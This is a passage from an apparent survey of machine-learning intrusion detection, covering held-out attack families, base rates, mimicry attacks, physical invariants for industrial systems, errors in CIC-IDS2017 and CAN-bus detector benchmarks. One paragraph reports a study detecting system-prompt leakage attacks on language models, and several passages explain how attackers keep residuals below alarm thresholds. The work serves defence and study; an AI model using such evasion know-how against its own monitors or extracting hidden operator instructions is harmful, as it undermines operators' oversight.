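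When attack categories were left out of training, the SVM did worse than the other two detectors on the easier categories but 8 to 20 points better on the three hardest. Kus and colleagues suggest that a model that fits known attacks very closely is less likely to catch different ones. Zaro's results are evidence against this as a general rule, because the random forest was almost perfect on known attacks and also the best on unseen families.

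A second experiment, in which Kus and colleagues trained each detector on benign traffic and a single category of attack, helps explain the successes. When they trained the random forest only on the simpler kind of false sensor readings, it caught 55.0% of the more complex kind. Adding the other five categories, while still leaving out the complex kind, raised this only to 55.8%. Detection of the unseen category depended on one similar category, and there is little sign that a wider variety of attacks helped.

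With false pressure readings, too, training on one type can help a detector catch another without the reverse being true. Training on wildly wrong readings did little to help detect the type that mostly stays within the normal range. But when Kus and colleagues trained the random forest only on that type, it also caught a substantial share of other false readings. A plausible reason is that a simple cut-off catches wild values but misses in-range ones. To catch those, the detector has to use something else in the record, which may also help it detect the wilder values.

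How far detection falls can depend on how many related attack types are left out of training. When Kus and colleagues left out twelve types of malicious parameter command one at a time, most remained detectable. This is because several come in pairs that manipulate the same value, such as two that change the target pressure in different ways. Detection collapsed only when all twelve were left out, so a test that removed only single types would have made the same detector look much better.

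These results come from one laboratory installation. Kus and colleagues report averages over five folds but not how much the folds differed, which would have been useful given how much Zaro's results vary between seeds. They wanted to test more detectors, but when they requested the code for four other papers, they received only one reply, which was negative. They then tried to rebuild those detectors and could not reproduce the published results.

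A later study of electrical substations, *Detecting Zero-Day Attacks in Digital Substations via In-Context Learning* (2025), found similar unevenness. Each of the widely used learning methods had at least one failure, defined as an accuracy below 80% on some attack or any error on normal data. The researchers' method puts example records in a transformer's input so that the model can adapt without retraining. It had no failures when given the maximum number of examples, though one version failed in a case with none. Its training had covered 700 classes of attack, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the method and how much from the unusually broad training.

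### Why some results are much better

Sarhan and colleagues got better results from the same kind of test. They used UNSW-NB15, a synthetic dataset of 2.5 million flows with nine attack families, and a second version of the same recordings with features in NetFlow, a common format for flow records. On the original features, a random forest caught an average of 80.7% of the attacks in each held-out family, and a small neural network caught 85.5%. On the NetFlow features, they caught 87.4% and 92.5%. Both detectors caught nearly all the unseen backdoors and worms.

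Fuzzers, which send a program large amounts of random data to make it crash, were the main exception. With the original features, the random forest caught 14.8% of them and the neural network 20.1%.

A looser alarm threshold does not explain the better averages, because the random forest's false-positive rate never exceeded 0.4%, below Zaro's 1%. On the original features, the rate was about 0.36% in most tests but only 0.06% when Fuzzers were left out of training. In that test, the detector also missed most of the Fuzzers. Fuzzers may resemble benign traffic so closely that training on them causes extra false alarms.

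The averages are more likely high because the attack families in UNSW-NB15 are closely related. After one family is removed, eight remain, and exploits, shellcode, backdoors and worms can all be part of the same break-in. Sarhan and colleagues measured small statistical distances between most held-out attacks and the rest, which fits this explanation. The attacks may also share incidental traits unrelated to hostility, because one traffic generator produced both the benign and the attack traffic. Sarhan and colleagues removed addresses, ports and timestamps, but their experiment does not rule out subtler traces.

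Detection of unseen attacks also depends on the features used to describe them. When Sarhan and colleagues switched the neural network to NetFlow features and kept the attacks the same, its detection of unseen Fuzzers rose from 20.1% to 76.2%, while its detection of unseen exploits fell from 90.3% to 81.5%.

On Zaro's second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the tree models came closer to the results of Sarhan and colleagues. Over three seeds, the random forest caught an average of 83.3% of held-out families and XGBoost caught 71.0%, but the 1D-CNN still caught only 28.5%. XGBoost caught 4.2% of unseen password guessing in the 2017 data and all of it in the 2018 data. Detection remained low for port scans (17.9%) and web attacks (14.5%). A family's detection rate in one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its rate in another.

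Even the same recordings can produce opposite results. The random forest in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* caught none of 157 unseen bot flows from CIC-IDS2017, while Zaro's caught 94.0% of the bot flows in the corrected release. The experiments used different thresholds, but that cannot be the only reason. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, and the first forest's was 0.431, slightly worse than guessing. The corrected data, the choice of features and the other attack families in training may all have contributed.

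The smallest loss is in a different field, the detection of attempts to make a language model reveal its system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions). *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that when each of four attack families was left out of training in turn, its detector, AdvGuard, caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average and raised no false alarms. However, all four families use prompts to pursue the same goal, so they may differ from each other much less than a port scan differs from a flood. The benign test prompts also came from the same collection as those in training, so the result is weak evidence that AdvGuard would raise no false alarms on other users' prompts.

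This unevenness seems to be common. Guo (2023), in *A review of machine learning-based zero-day attack detection*, concluded that existing methods fall short in accuracy and recall, and perform too unevenly across types of attack.

### Altered versions of known attacks

A held-out-family test requires a new training run for each family. It would be easier to alter known attacks slightly and treat the results as new. Zaro originally planned to do this and use held-out families only as a check, but the detectors did so much better on the altered attacks than on the held-out families that the difference became the subject of the paper.

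Zaro altered only the 42 features that an attacker could plausibly influence by changing what the attacking machine sends and when. In the main comparison, the largest allowed change could roughly double a typical feature's value. Some of the alterations came from repeatedly querying the detector to find changes that would lower its score. In the worst case, the random forest and XGBoost each still caught 99.7% of the altered attacks, while the FT-Transformer caught 94.6% and the 1D-CNN caught 90.9%.

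The random forest and XGBoost were equally robust to altered flows, but their average detection of unseen families differed by 36 percentage points. The FT-Transformer was more robust than the other neural network but slightly worse at detecting unseen families. The tree models did better than the neural networks on both measures, but with only four models, the correlation between robustness and detection of unseen families is not statistically significant. The two measures probably differ because an altered flow stays close to the attack it came from, while a new family may be far from any attack in the training data.

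To check whether the alterations were too weak, Zaro ran an exact search on a sample of flows for the tree models, looking for any permitted alteration that would avoid an alarm. At the same setting, the search proved that no such alteration existed for at least 99.8% of the random forest's flows and, to the nearest tenth of a percent, all of XGBoost's. There is no such proof for the neural networks, so their robustness may be overstated.

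Another objection is that between 74% and 93% of the altered flows were impossible in practice, because they broke arithmetic rules that real flows obey. For example, bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. Zaro repeated the experiment with eight such rules enforced, and the gap hardly changed. However, a flow that obeys these rules may still be one that no sequence of real packets would produce.

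### A held-out family is still a known family

These averages don't estimate how well a detector would catch the next attack, because the held-out families are not a random sample of all attacks. An adaptive attacker would use whatever the detector misses most, which for XGBoost in the 2017 data would be password guessing, with a detection rate of 4.2%.

Researchers also knew every held-out family before the test began, since someone had run a working version of the attack and labelled the traffic. For the 1998 evaluation, Lippmann and colleagues developed four new attacks. In one, malicious software on the victim's machine exchanged commands and files with the attacker through what looked like ordinary web browsing. The three best systems all missed all four new attacks, and they all missed five of the eleven other attacks absent from training. The sample is small, but it suggests that a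 test with existing attacks may be easier than one with attacks invented for the purpose.

Held-out families and zero-day attacks are also new in different ways. Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026), in *Zero Day Attacks*, reviewed 42 documented incidents and two public lists of 380 and 892 records, and found that the exploited flaw was new, not the attacker's behaviour. This finding partly reflects their sources, since both lists consist of exploited software vulnerabilities. It is still a good reason not to treat a held-out-family result as a measure of zero-day detection.

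An attack on an unknown flaw may also leave very little for a detector to find. Another attack that Lippmann and colleagues developed in 1998 was a single email that exploited a flaw in the mail server to add an entry to the machine's password file. The attacker could then log in with full privileges.

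## Can a detector work without examples of attacks?

Without examples of attacks, a detector needs another standard for judging activity. It can learn what is normal from recordings, as benign-only detectors do, or engineers can write down how the system should behave. Neither method depends on which attacks someone has recorded.

### How a benign-only detector scores a record

An autoencoder compresses each record into a middle layer that holds fewer numbers than the record has features, so it can rebuild benign records well only by using regularities among the features. Suppose a pump's speed varies between 10 and 60, and its flow is always close to twice its speed. A single number in the middle layer is then enough to rebuild both values.

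The simplest autoencoder of this kind would rebuild a normal record with speed 50 and flow 102 as 50.8 and 101.6. The score is the sum of the squared errors, 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.8. If an attacker falsifies the flow reading as 20 while the speed is 50, the network rebuilds the record as 18 and 36, and the score rises to 32² + 16² = 1,280. Separate limits on each feature would miss the false reading, because a speed of 50 and a flow of 20 both occur in normal operation, but not together.

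Process engineers used this principle long before neural networks became common. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) describes how, by the early 1990s, they used principal component analysis to find straight-line relations among sensors and raised an alarm when readings departed too far from those relations. A neural network can also learn curved relations and patterns over time.

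An isolation forest makes random cuts in small samples of benign records and scores a record by how quickly the cuts isolate it. The standard score is

score = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the record and c is the average expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 records. A record isolated after 4 cuts scores 0.76, and one that needs 12 scores 0.44.

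To set the threshold, researchers usually score benign records that they kept out of training. With 10,000 such records, a threshold just below the 100th highest score gives a false-positive rate of 1%, and one just below the 10th highest gives 0.1%. Because this method uses no attacks, it determines only the false-positive rate, not how many attacks will score above the threshold. Very low false-positive rates also require a lot of data. At a target of 1 in 100,000, only ten of a million benign records would score above the threshold.

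*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) points out that normal process behaviour is usually easier to collect than a varied set of attacks. But the recording used for training must be free of attacks, because the detector learns any intrusion in it as part of normal operation. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, mentions that an attacker can exploit this by gradually training a detector to accept illegitimate activity as normal.

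### Unusual events and rare attacks

Sommer and Paxson's objection about office networks, that an unusual event need not be hostile, also applies to physical systems. *Sherlock* (2025), a dataset for studying intrusion detection in power grids, includes harmless switching events that change the measurements drastically and for long periods.

False alarms become a serious burden when attacks are rare. Suppose a network carries a million flows a day, 100 of them hostile, and a detector catches 76% of the hostile flows and wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones. The 76% is about the average that the random forest reached on held-out families in Zaro's main experiment. The detector would raise 76 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 133 would be real. At five minutes per alarm, analysts would need about 840 hours to check one day's 10,075 alarms.

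Axelsson explained the problem with Bayes' theorem. If I means that a record belongs to an intrusion and A means that it raises an alarm, the share of alarms that are real is

P(I|A) = P(I) P(A|I) / [P(I) P(A|I) + P(¬I) P(A|¬I)]

Here P(A|I) is the detection rate, P(A|¬I) is the false-positive rate, and P(I) is the base rate, the share of records that belong to intrusions. Axelsson imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that produces a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, which gives a base rate of 0.00002.

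Even a detector that caught every intrusion would then need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, the share would still be 58%. But if it caught every intrusion and its false-positive rate was 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. When intrusions are this rare, lowering the false-positive rate matters much more than raising the detection rate.

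It is less certain how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on research from power stations, paper mills and similar settings. It suggested that most operators would lose faith in a system long before half its alarms were false. He also cited old advice to burglars to tackle an electronic alarm during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

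Grouping related records into incidents for analysts to investigate reduces the number of alarms, but it may not increase the share that are real, because it reduces the number of benign items as well as hostile ones. When Axelsson treated every ten records as one event, his site had 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile, so the base rate was unchanged. He accepted that his assumptions fit less well when a detector looks for a stolen account, because the thief's behaviour may affect many events.

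Another option is to wait for confirmation. If two detectors each had the rates in the example above, made errors independently, and both had to raise an alarm, there would be about 58 true alarms and 100 false ones. More than a third of the alarms would be real, but the detectors would miss 42 hostile flows instead of 24. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because an unusual but harmless backup could trigger both detectors. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal is costly but ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond.

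### Attacks that look normal

The attacks discussed so far are unusual, but attackers can also make their attacks look normal. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002), Wagner and Soto studied this tactic against anomaly detectors that run on an individual computer. Such a detector typically learns the usual sequences of requests that a program makes to the operating system, such as opening or reading a file. In a mimicry attack, the intruder disguises the hostile actions as behaviour the detector accepts, for instance by surrounding them with harmless requests in a familiar order.

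Wagner and Soto developed a method for assessing how well a detector withstands such attacks, used it to defeat one published detector, and confirmed the result with a working example. This weakness differs from the one in the held-out-family tests, because a benign-only detector that may flag a new attack may still miss an old one that someone has rewritten to evade it.

An attacker who uses mimicry must still achieve the goal using only behaviour that the detector classifies as normal. A detector can make this harder by checking more features, such as which file a program opens as well as the order of its requests. But harmless activity can also look unusual on each added feature, so this may cause more false alarms.

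### What can be learned from normal data alone?

Mimicry suggests that no amount of normal data can guarantee detection of every attack. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) posed this kind of question mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* Out-of-distribution data comes from a source absent from training. For a detector trained only on benign data, this includes attacks. The paper's setting allows the training data to contain several known classes, and benign-only detection is the case with a single normal class.

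Each situation a detector might face combines some kind of normal data with some kind of unseen data. Detection is learnable for a collection of these situations if a single training method, given more and more normal data but no unseen examples, gets as close as desired to the best available rule in every situation.

If the collection includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where the detector has only one rule available. This is because the same record can be normal or hostile. Suppose one type of record makes up 10% of normal traffic, and an attacker sends nothing else. If attacks are 1% of all traffic, flagging that type catches every attack but raises false alarms on 9.9% of all traffic, so ignoring it produces fewer errors. If attacks are half of all traffic, flagging it still catches every attack and raises false alarms on only 5% of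 all traffic, so flagging it produces fewer errors. The normal training data is identical in both cases, so the detector cannot learn from it which rule to choose.

Detection can be unlearnable even if normal and unseen data never overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this for all situations without overlap, under three conditions:

- For any given record, at least one available rule flags it.
- The available rules have limited complexity, measured by a finite VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible combination.
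- There is no limit to how many different records a rule can accept as normal.

For ordinary fully connected neural networks, they found that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital records have a finite number of possible values, but the number is usually too large for this to help much in practice. An eight-byte CAN payload has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible values. At 2,000 messages a second, it would take about 290 million years to send each one once.

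Fang and colleagues added similar impossibility results for AUROC in a later version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). Even ranking unseen data above normal data may therefore not be learnable, so the difficulty isn't limited to choosing the alarm threshold.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found that detection is learnable if normal and unseen data are always more than a known distance apart. They also confirmed that a lack of overlap between the two is not enough alone, even with no restriction on the rules and no fixed limit on the amount of data.

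Suppose every attack is more than a known distance from all normal data. A detector can then accept everything within that distance of a recorded normal example and flag the rest. It will never accept an attack, and its false alarms will become rarer as it collects more normal examples. If the range of normal data is also bounded, some fixed amount of data is enough in every situation.

The invented vehicle from earlier, for example, had normal traffic of 50 to 200 messages a second. If every attack differed from normal traffic by more than 50 messages a second, the detector could safely accept rates up to 250. It would then allow a harmless 210 and still flag the moderate flood of 400. But an attacker who sent 230 messages a second would violate that assumption and go undetected. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove results for other conditions, such as smoothly varying distributions, but attackers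 don't have to satisfy those either.

These theorems concern guarantees across whole collections of situations, so they don't show that a benign-only detector must fail in a given plant. Such a detector may do very well where attacks happen to stand out. Fang and colleagues say that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from normal ones in content and style, but they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. The theorems also don't rule out adding knowledge that is not in the normal data, for example through a written specification.

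### Writing down correct behaviour

A protocol specification states which messages a device may send, in what order and with what values. If the invented vehicle's design allows only command values from 0 to 63, a detector can flag 200 and 201 even if no one has recorded an attack that uses them. A rule can also depend on circumstances. For example, "Never unlock the doors above 10 km/h" would catch an ordinary command sent at a dangerous moment, which the earlier rules would miss.

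Control-flow rules can catch some zero-day attacks on software. When a function finishes, for example, the program should return to the place that called it. If an attacker uses a memory error to send the program somewhere else, a monitor can flag the jump even if nobody knew about the error. But if the attacker only changes a stored value, such as a target pressure, the program may carry out its usual steps in the usual order and break no control-flow rule.

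A good specification should cause few false alarms on legitimate behaviour that did not occur during recording. But Kus and colleagues note that industrial devices serve application-specific purposes, so fitting a detector to one installation takes a lot of effort. This is one reason researchers turned to machine learning.

Some detectors learn the rules from data instead. *Sherlock* tested five detectors, one of which looks for relations that always held in training and raises an alarm when one of them fails. This saves work but brings back a weakness of benign-only detection. If two switches were never open together during the recording, the detector can't determine whether that was a safety requirement or a coincidence.

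### A water tank with a false level reading

Physical laws are especially useful as specifications because an attacker cannot change them. The water level in a tank, for instance, has to agree with the flow in and out:

expected level = previous level + (inflow − outflow) × time / area

Suppose a tank has a base of 2 square metres and a water level of 1.00 m. Water enters at 10 litres a second and leaves at 6, so the tank gains 240 litres in a minute and the level should rise by 12 cm to 1.12 m. An attacker who wants the tank to overflow makes the level sensor keep reporting 1.00 m. After a minute, the residual, the difference between the expected and reported levels, is 12 cm.

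Real meters are slightly inaccurate, so engineers first measure the residual during trusted operation. Suppose it averages 0.8 cm and exceeds 3 cm in one minute out of 1,000. An alarm limit of 3 cm then causes about 1.4 false alarms a day and catches the frozen reading after one minute. The residual would be the same whether the attacker used a stolen password, a malicious update or an unknown flaw. An invariant, a relation that should always hold, can therefore catch attacks that nobody has seen before.

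A more patient attacker could report a rise of 10 cm a minute instead of the true 12 cm. If the detector calculates each expected level from the last reported one, the residual is only 2 cm and never triggers the alarm. After ten minutes, the reported level reaches 2.00 m and the controller closes the inlet. By then, the real level would have reached 2.20 m, so a tank 2.15 m high would already have overflowed.

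To catch small errors that persist, the detector can add them up. Sabaliauskaite, Ng and colleagues (2017), in *A comprehensive approach, and a case study, for conducting attack detection experiments*, used such a method, called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), on a small mobile robot:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + rₖ − b)

Here rₖ is the size of the residual at step k, and S is the running sum, which triggers an alarm when it passes a threshold. They set b slightly above the average residual in trusted operation, so the sum tends to return to zero when errors are ordinary. They chose the threshold by trial to keep false alarms down. For the tank, b could be 1 cm and the threshold 5 cm.

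| False reading | Residual each minute | Single limit of 3 cm | Running sum, threshold 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level frozen | 12 cm | Alarm after 1 minute | Alarm after 1 minute |
| Rise understated by 2 cm a minute | 2 cm | No alarm | Alarm after 6 minutes |
| Rise understated by 1 cm a minute | 1 cm | No alarm | No alarm |

The running sum catches the 2 cm attack when the real level is 1.72 m, well before the tank overflows. An attacker who knows b and can read the flow meters could keep the residual at exactly 1 cm. If they start when the level is 1.00 m, the inlet closes at a real level of about 2.09 m, and the tank does not overflow. The tank does overflow if they start early enough to build up an error of more than 15 cm. A hidden attack is therefore still possible, but the running sum forces the attacker to work more slowly, which gives the operators more time to notice in some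 other way.

Sabaliauskaite and colleagues tested attacks on a robot that drove towards a foam wall, slowing as it got closer, and stopped 0.3 m away. At its starting point, 1.5 m from the wall, the formula for its speed gives 0.3 m a second, so the next distance reading, a tenth of a second later, should be 3 cm lower. Besides crude false readings, the researchers designed stealthy attacks that used knowledge of the robot's physical model and the alarm threshold. They also switched off detection for the first 10 cm of each run, because the robot's behaviour varied too much while it warmed up. Many machines may need a similar exemption during start-up, which an attacker could exploit.

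### Harm outside the rules

A water-balance rule detects false readings, but not every harmful action. If an attacker opens the inlet and all the sensor readings are correct, the level rises as the equation predicts, and the residual stays near zero until the tank overflows. The engineers need a separate rule for the maximum level. An attacker might also switch the pump on and off rapidly until it wears out, which breaks neither rule. The engineers have to anticipate each kind of harm, or at least set a limit that covers it, so a specification can be incomplete, much as a training set can.

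An attacker who controls several sensors can also make their readings consistent. In the tank, a false inflow reading of 6 litres a second would match the frozen level. To defend against this, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues describe using an independent sensor that accepts no traffic from the system's network, so an intruder there cannot change its measurements. In their experiment, one of the robot's two front distance sensors controlled its movement and the other served as the check. Someone who physically interferes with both could still deceive the robot.

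### Does regular traffic make detection easier?

In principle, both methods suit industrial systems better than office networks. Kus and colleagues explain that many industrial sensors report at fixed intervals and that the messages are closely tied to a physical process, which can reveal even a small manipulation, such as a slight change to the acidity in a water treatment plant. Vehicle traffic is similarly regular. If one control unit sends a message every 10 milliseconds and another sends one every second, an interval of 100 milliseconds is abnormal for both, even though it lies between their normal values. *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* therefore compares each message identifier with its own normal baseline, and reports that this detects attacks effectively even when attackers reuse legitimate identifiers.

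*ProvICS* (2026) provides encouraging evidence from an industrial dataset with 32 attack phases. The researchers trained three autoencoders on benign data only. The first used provenance, the record of which programs and devices caused which actions, and detected 24 phases. The second used data from the physical process and detected 17, and the third used messages in Modbus, a common industrial protocol, and detected 22. Putting the three scores on a common scale and adding them produced a detector that caught all 32 phases and raised false alarms in 1.40% of benign time windows.

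That is far better than Zaro's benign-only detectors, which caught at most about a tenth of unseen attack flows at a similar false-positive rate, but the two results are not directly comparable. Catching a phase is easier than catching every flow, because a phase contains many chances to raise an alarm. Similar false-positive rates can also produce very different numbers of false alarms. If each window lasted one minute, 1.40% would mean about 20 false alarms a day, compared with about 10,000 on the network with a million flows. Part of the advantage of an industrial system may be that the detector makes fewer decisions.

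Combining detectors helps because each attack affects different features. *Poster: Towards Selecting Threat Appropriate Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) gives the example of a flooding attack, which a timing-based detector could catch quite well but one that monitors the process state might miss, because the water level in the tank would stay normal. The method of combining them also matters. When *ProvICS* gave each autoencoder its own threshold and accepted an alarm from any of them, the false-positive rate was 1.31% and detection fell to 29 phases. Adding the scores can reveal an attack that raises all three slightly but none enough to trigger an alarm by itself.

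The most demanding recent test is less encouraging. Blakely, at Argonne National Laboratory, compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real facility that uses liquid sodium. He simulated attacks by adding disturbances to recordings of normal operation. These included slowly drifting sensors, replayed readings, and linked sensors that moved together so that the physical relations still held. He set the false-positive rate at 0.1%. The main results are for attackers who know how the process works and keep every value within its sensor's allowed range, so a simple limit alarm would not go off.

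On the simulator, the classical detectors reached a detection rate of 1.00 for six of the seven disturbances that could run there, and the neural networks reached 0.89 or better for two of the seven. Detection rates fell unevenly on the real facility, where the neural networks did worst. Detectors that did well on the simulator tended to do well on the real facility, so a simulator may help engineers choose a detector. But they could not use it to predict how often the detector would raise an alarm in the real facility.

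Blakely's method is limited because he altered recordings after the event, so the rest of the process could not react to the false values. He also does not show that an attacker could physically produce every disturbance or that it would do damage. The simulated attackers did not query the detector or adjust their attacks to stay below its threshold, as a stronger opponent would. Even the strict false-positive rate might be too high for some control rooms, because a detector that judged one record a second at a rate of 0.1% would raise about 86 false alarms a day.

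## Do benchmark results hold on other networks, in other vehicles and in service?

An intrusion detector that recognises an attack on one network may miss the same attack on another, or raise too many false alarms there to be usable. Its benchmark score is a poor predictor of either problem if the training and test records come from the same recording.

### A new attack or a new environment?

A held-out-family test changes only the attack. Moving a detector to another network or vehicle changes the devices, their normal traffic and often the software that turns packets into features, so detection can get worse even if every attack is familiar. If the detector mistakes a new car's normal traffic for an attack, recordings of that traffic might help, but more attack examples would not.

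Public datasets rarely let researchers separate the two causes, because each dataset has its own network and attacks. One exception is the Automotive CAN Bus Intrusion Dataset v2 (CIDv2), which contains the same attacks on an Opel Astra, a Renault Clio and a laboratory testbed. *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, by Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, used it to test a detector called AssocRules, which had a balanced accuracy of 90.0% on the Clio and 50.0% on the Astra. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign records that raise no alarm, so guessing scores 50%. Because the attacks were identical, Koltai and colleagues think the difference more likely comes from the cars' normal traffic.

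### Errors in a popular dataset

A detector's scores can also differ between datasets because one of them contains mistakes. CIC-IDS2017, the source of Zaro's main held-out-family results, is one of the most widely used network datasets. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen traced it from the raw packets to the published scores, found errors at every stage, and reconstructed or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic records.

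The most common error was in how the dataset's software, CICFlowMeter, handled the end of a connection. Under TCP, the protocol behind most web and email traffic, a connection closes only after both sides have sent a packet marked FIN, but CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first FIN. The last packets, usually two, then became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset and about half the flows in several attack categories. They contained no sign of an attack, but the attack tools left small differences in them, such as header length, that a model could learn.

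The labels were also unreliable. The dataset's creators labelled a flow as an attack if it ran between the attacker and the victim during the attack period, whatever it contained. In the botnet recording, the controller rejected about two out of three attempts by infected machines to contact it, but the rejected attempts still counted as botnet traffic. Engelen and colleagues gave the label "attempted" to attack flows in which the attacker sent no data. Relabelling these flows and repairing the fragments reduced the botnet class from 1,956 flows to 738 and the web password guessing class from 1,507 to 151.

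Reprocessing cannot fix every error. The largest attack class, DoS Hulk, came from an outdated tool that is supposed to keep the server's connections open for about two minutes. The tool requested that the server close them, which made the attack ineffective. A detector that catches all of these flows has therefore learned to recognise traffic from an attack that did not work.

To measure the effect of their corrections, the researchers trained a random forest on 75% of each version of the dataset and tested it on the rest.

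| Attack class | Detection rate, original | Detection rate, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 45% | 99% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 85% | 91% | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 11% | 67% | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Port scanning | 99% | 97% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Weighted average, including benign | 99% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The corrections mostly raised the scores, so the errors had made some attacks look harder to detect than they were. But the botnet scores before and after correction are for different tasks, because the corrected test counted attempted attacks as benign and the detector no longer had to flag failed connections. Engelen and colleagues argue that a detector that processes one flow at a time cannot determine whether a failed connection belongs to an attack. Their argument is reasonable, but an operator would probably still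 want to know that an infected machine keeps trying to reach its controller.

The original botnet result also depended on a shortcut. The random forest had learned to detect packets marked RST, which reset a connection, so it was recognising failed connections rather than the botnet's activity.

Benign flows and a few large attack classes dominate the weighted average, so it did not change. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) likewise found that random forests scored highly on both the original and the corrected data. High average scores are therefore poor evidence that a dataset is sound.

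*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports further problems: packets in the wrong order, duplicated packets and unlabelled attacks. Unlabelled attacks contaminate the normal data that benign-only detectors learn from. They also distort testing, because a correct alarm on one counts as a false alarm. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the checks to CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which was built with the same flow software.

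*Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists corrected releases of both datasets and a separate reconstruction, LYCOS-IDS2017, so two papers that name the same benchmark may have used different records. Even a corrected version can contain many copies of the same record. Engelen and colleagues' version has 159,023 port-scan flows, but Zaro had only 7,695 left after cleaning his release, presumably because most of the flows had identical features. With a random split, copies of one record can end up in both the training and the test data, so a detector can score higher by memorising them.

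### Mistakes in the test itself

Researchers can also misuse a sound dataset. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) lists ten common mistakes, including unrepresentative samples, wrong labels, spurious correlations and tests confined to the laboratory. Drawing on that work, Koltai and colleagues warn that traces of the recording process can let even very simple methods score surprisingly well.

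One such mistake is temporal leakage, in which information from the future influences training. For example, if a researcher divides every packet count by the largest count in the whole dataset, and that count comes from a flood in the test period, the training values depend on an attack that has not happened yet. El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026) recommend splitting the data by time and calculating such statistics only from earlier records. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, their paper, reports that performance falls substantially when researchers use time-ordered splits, other datasets or realistic proportions of attacks.

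Published results can also contain simple arithmetic errors. Koltai and colleagues dropped one widely cited vehicle detector from their comparison after finding that its published results appeared to swap true positives and true negatives. The detector's developers confirmed the mistake. In the earlier example with 100 attack records and 9,900 benign ones, the same swap would raise the detection rate from 90% to 99.9% and the precision from about 48% to 99.0%.

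### Three ways to attack a vehicle's CAN bus

A vehicle's CAN bus is a shared line with no check on who sends a message, so an attacker with access to it can pose as a control unit. Koltai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attack.

In a fabrication attack, the attacker adds forged messages while the real control unit keeps sending its own. Suppose the speed message normally appears 100 times a second, and an attacker sends another 100 a second to make the dashboard show a false speed. The values conflict and the message rate doubles, so a detector can notice the attack by counting messages, without reading their contents. Floods, random messages and forged commands are all fabrication attacks.

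In a suspension attack, the attacker stops a control unit from sending messages, so there is no malicious message to inspect.

In a masquerade attack, the attacker both silences the real unit and sends forged messages with its identifier at its usual rate. The bus still carries 100 speed messages a second, so counting them doesn't reveal the attack. The detector has to either find an error in the data, such as a reported speed that doesn't match the engine's revolutions, or identify the sender from its electrical signal.

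Masquerade attacks require much more skill than fabrication attacks, but researchers have demonstrated them. For years, most detectors targeted fabrication. An earlier review of 42 approaches, which Koltai and colleagues cite, found that 86% dealt with fabrication and 7% with masquerade attacks. Researchers have since given masquerade attacks more attention.

The recordings also have weaknesses. In OTIDS, an early dataset, the attack labelled "impersonation" is really fabrication, because the genuine messages continue. In the Car-Hacking dataset, researchers recorded normal traffic while the car was moving and attacks while it was stationary, so a detector could score well by recognising that the car was stationary.

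### Five detectors on seven vehicle datasets

Koltai and colleagues rebuilt five published detectors and tested them on seven public datasets. All five learned from benign traffic alone. Three of them faced injected messages:

- AssocRules learns which vehicle states normally occur together, using the data in the messages.
- FlowNGram learns the usual order of message identifiers.
- MBA-OCSVM draws a boundary around normal traffic, using identifiers, message frequency and other statistics.

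The table gives their balanced accuracy as a percentage.

| Dataset | AssocRules | FlowNGram | MBA-OCSVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIDS | 50.0 | 50.0 | 89.0 |
| CIDv2, Opel Astra | 50.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| CIDv2, laboratory testbed | 72.7 | 66.4 | 85.0 |
| CIDv2, Renault Clio | 90.0 | 71.0 | 87.2 |
| Car-Hacking | 98.8 | 82.8 | 98.3 |
| CrySyS | 97.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| DAGA | 67.6 | 99.8 | 56.6 |
| ROAD | 57.8 | 55.6 | 96.5 |

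Each detector did very well on a dataset its developers had used. FlowNGram reached 99.8% on DAGA, where it was first tested, and the other two reached at least 98% on Car-Hacking. The detectors' ranking varied across the other datasets. In every row, at least one detector scored above 80%, which supports the researchers' case for combining detectors. But an engineer with a new car would not know which detector to trust without labelled attacks on that car.

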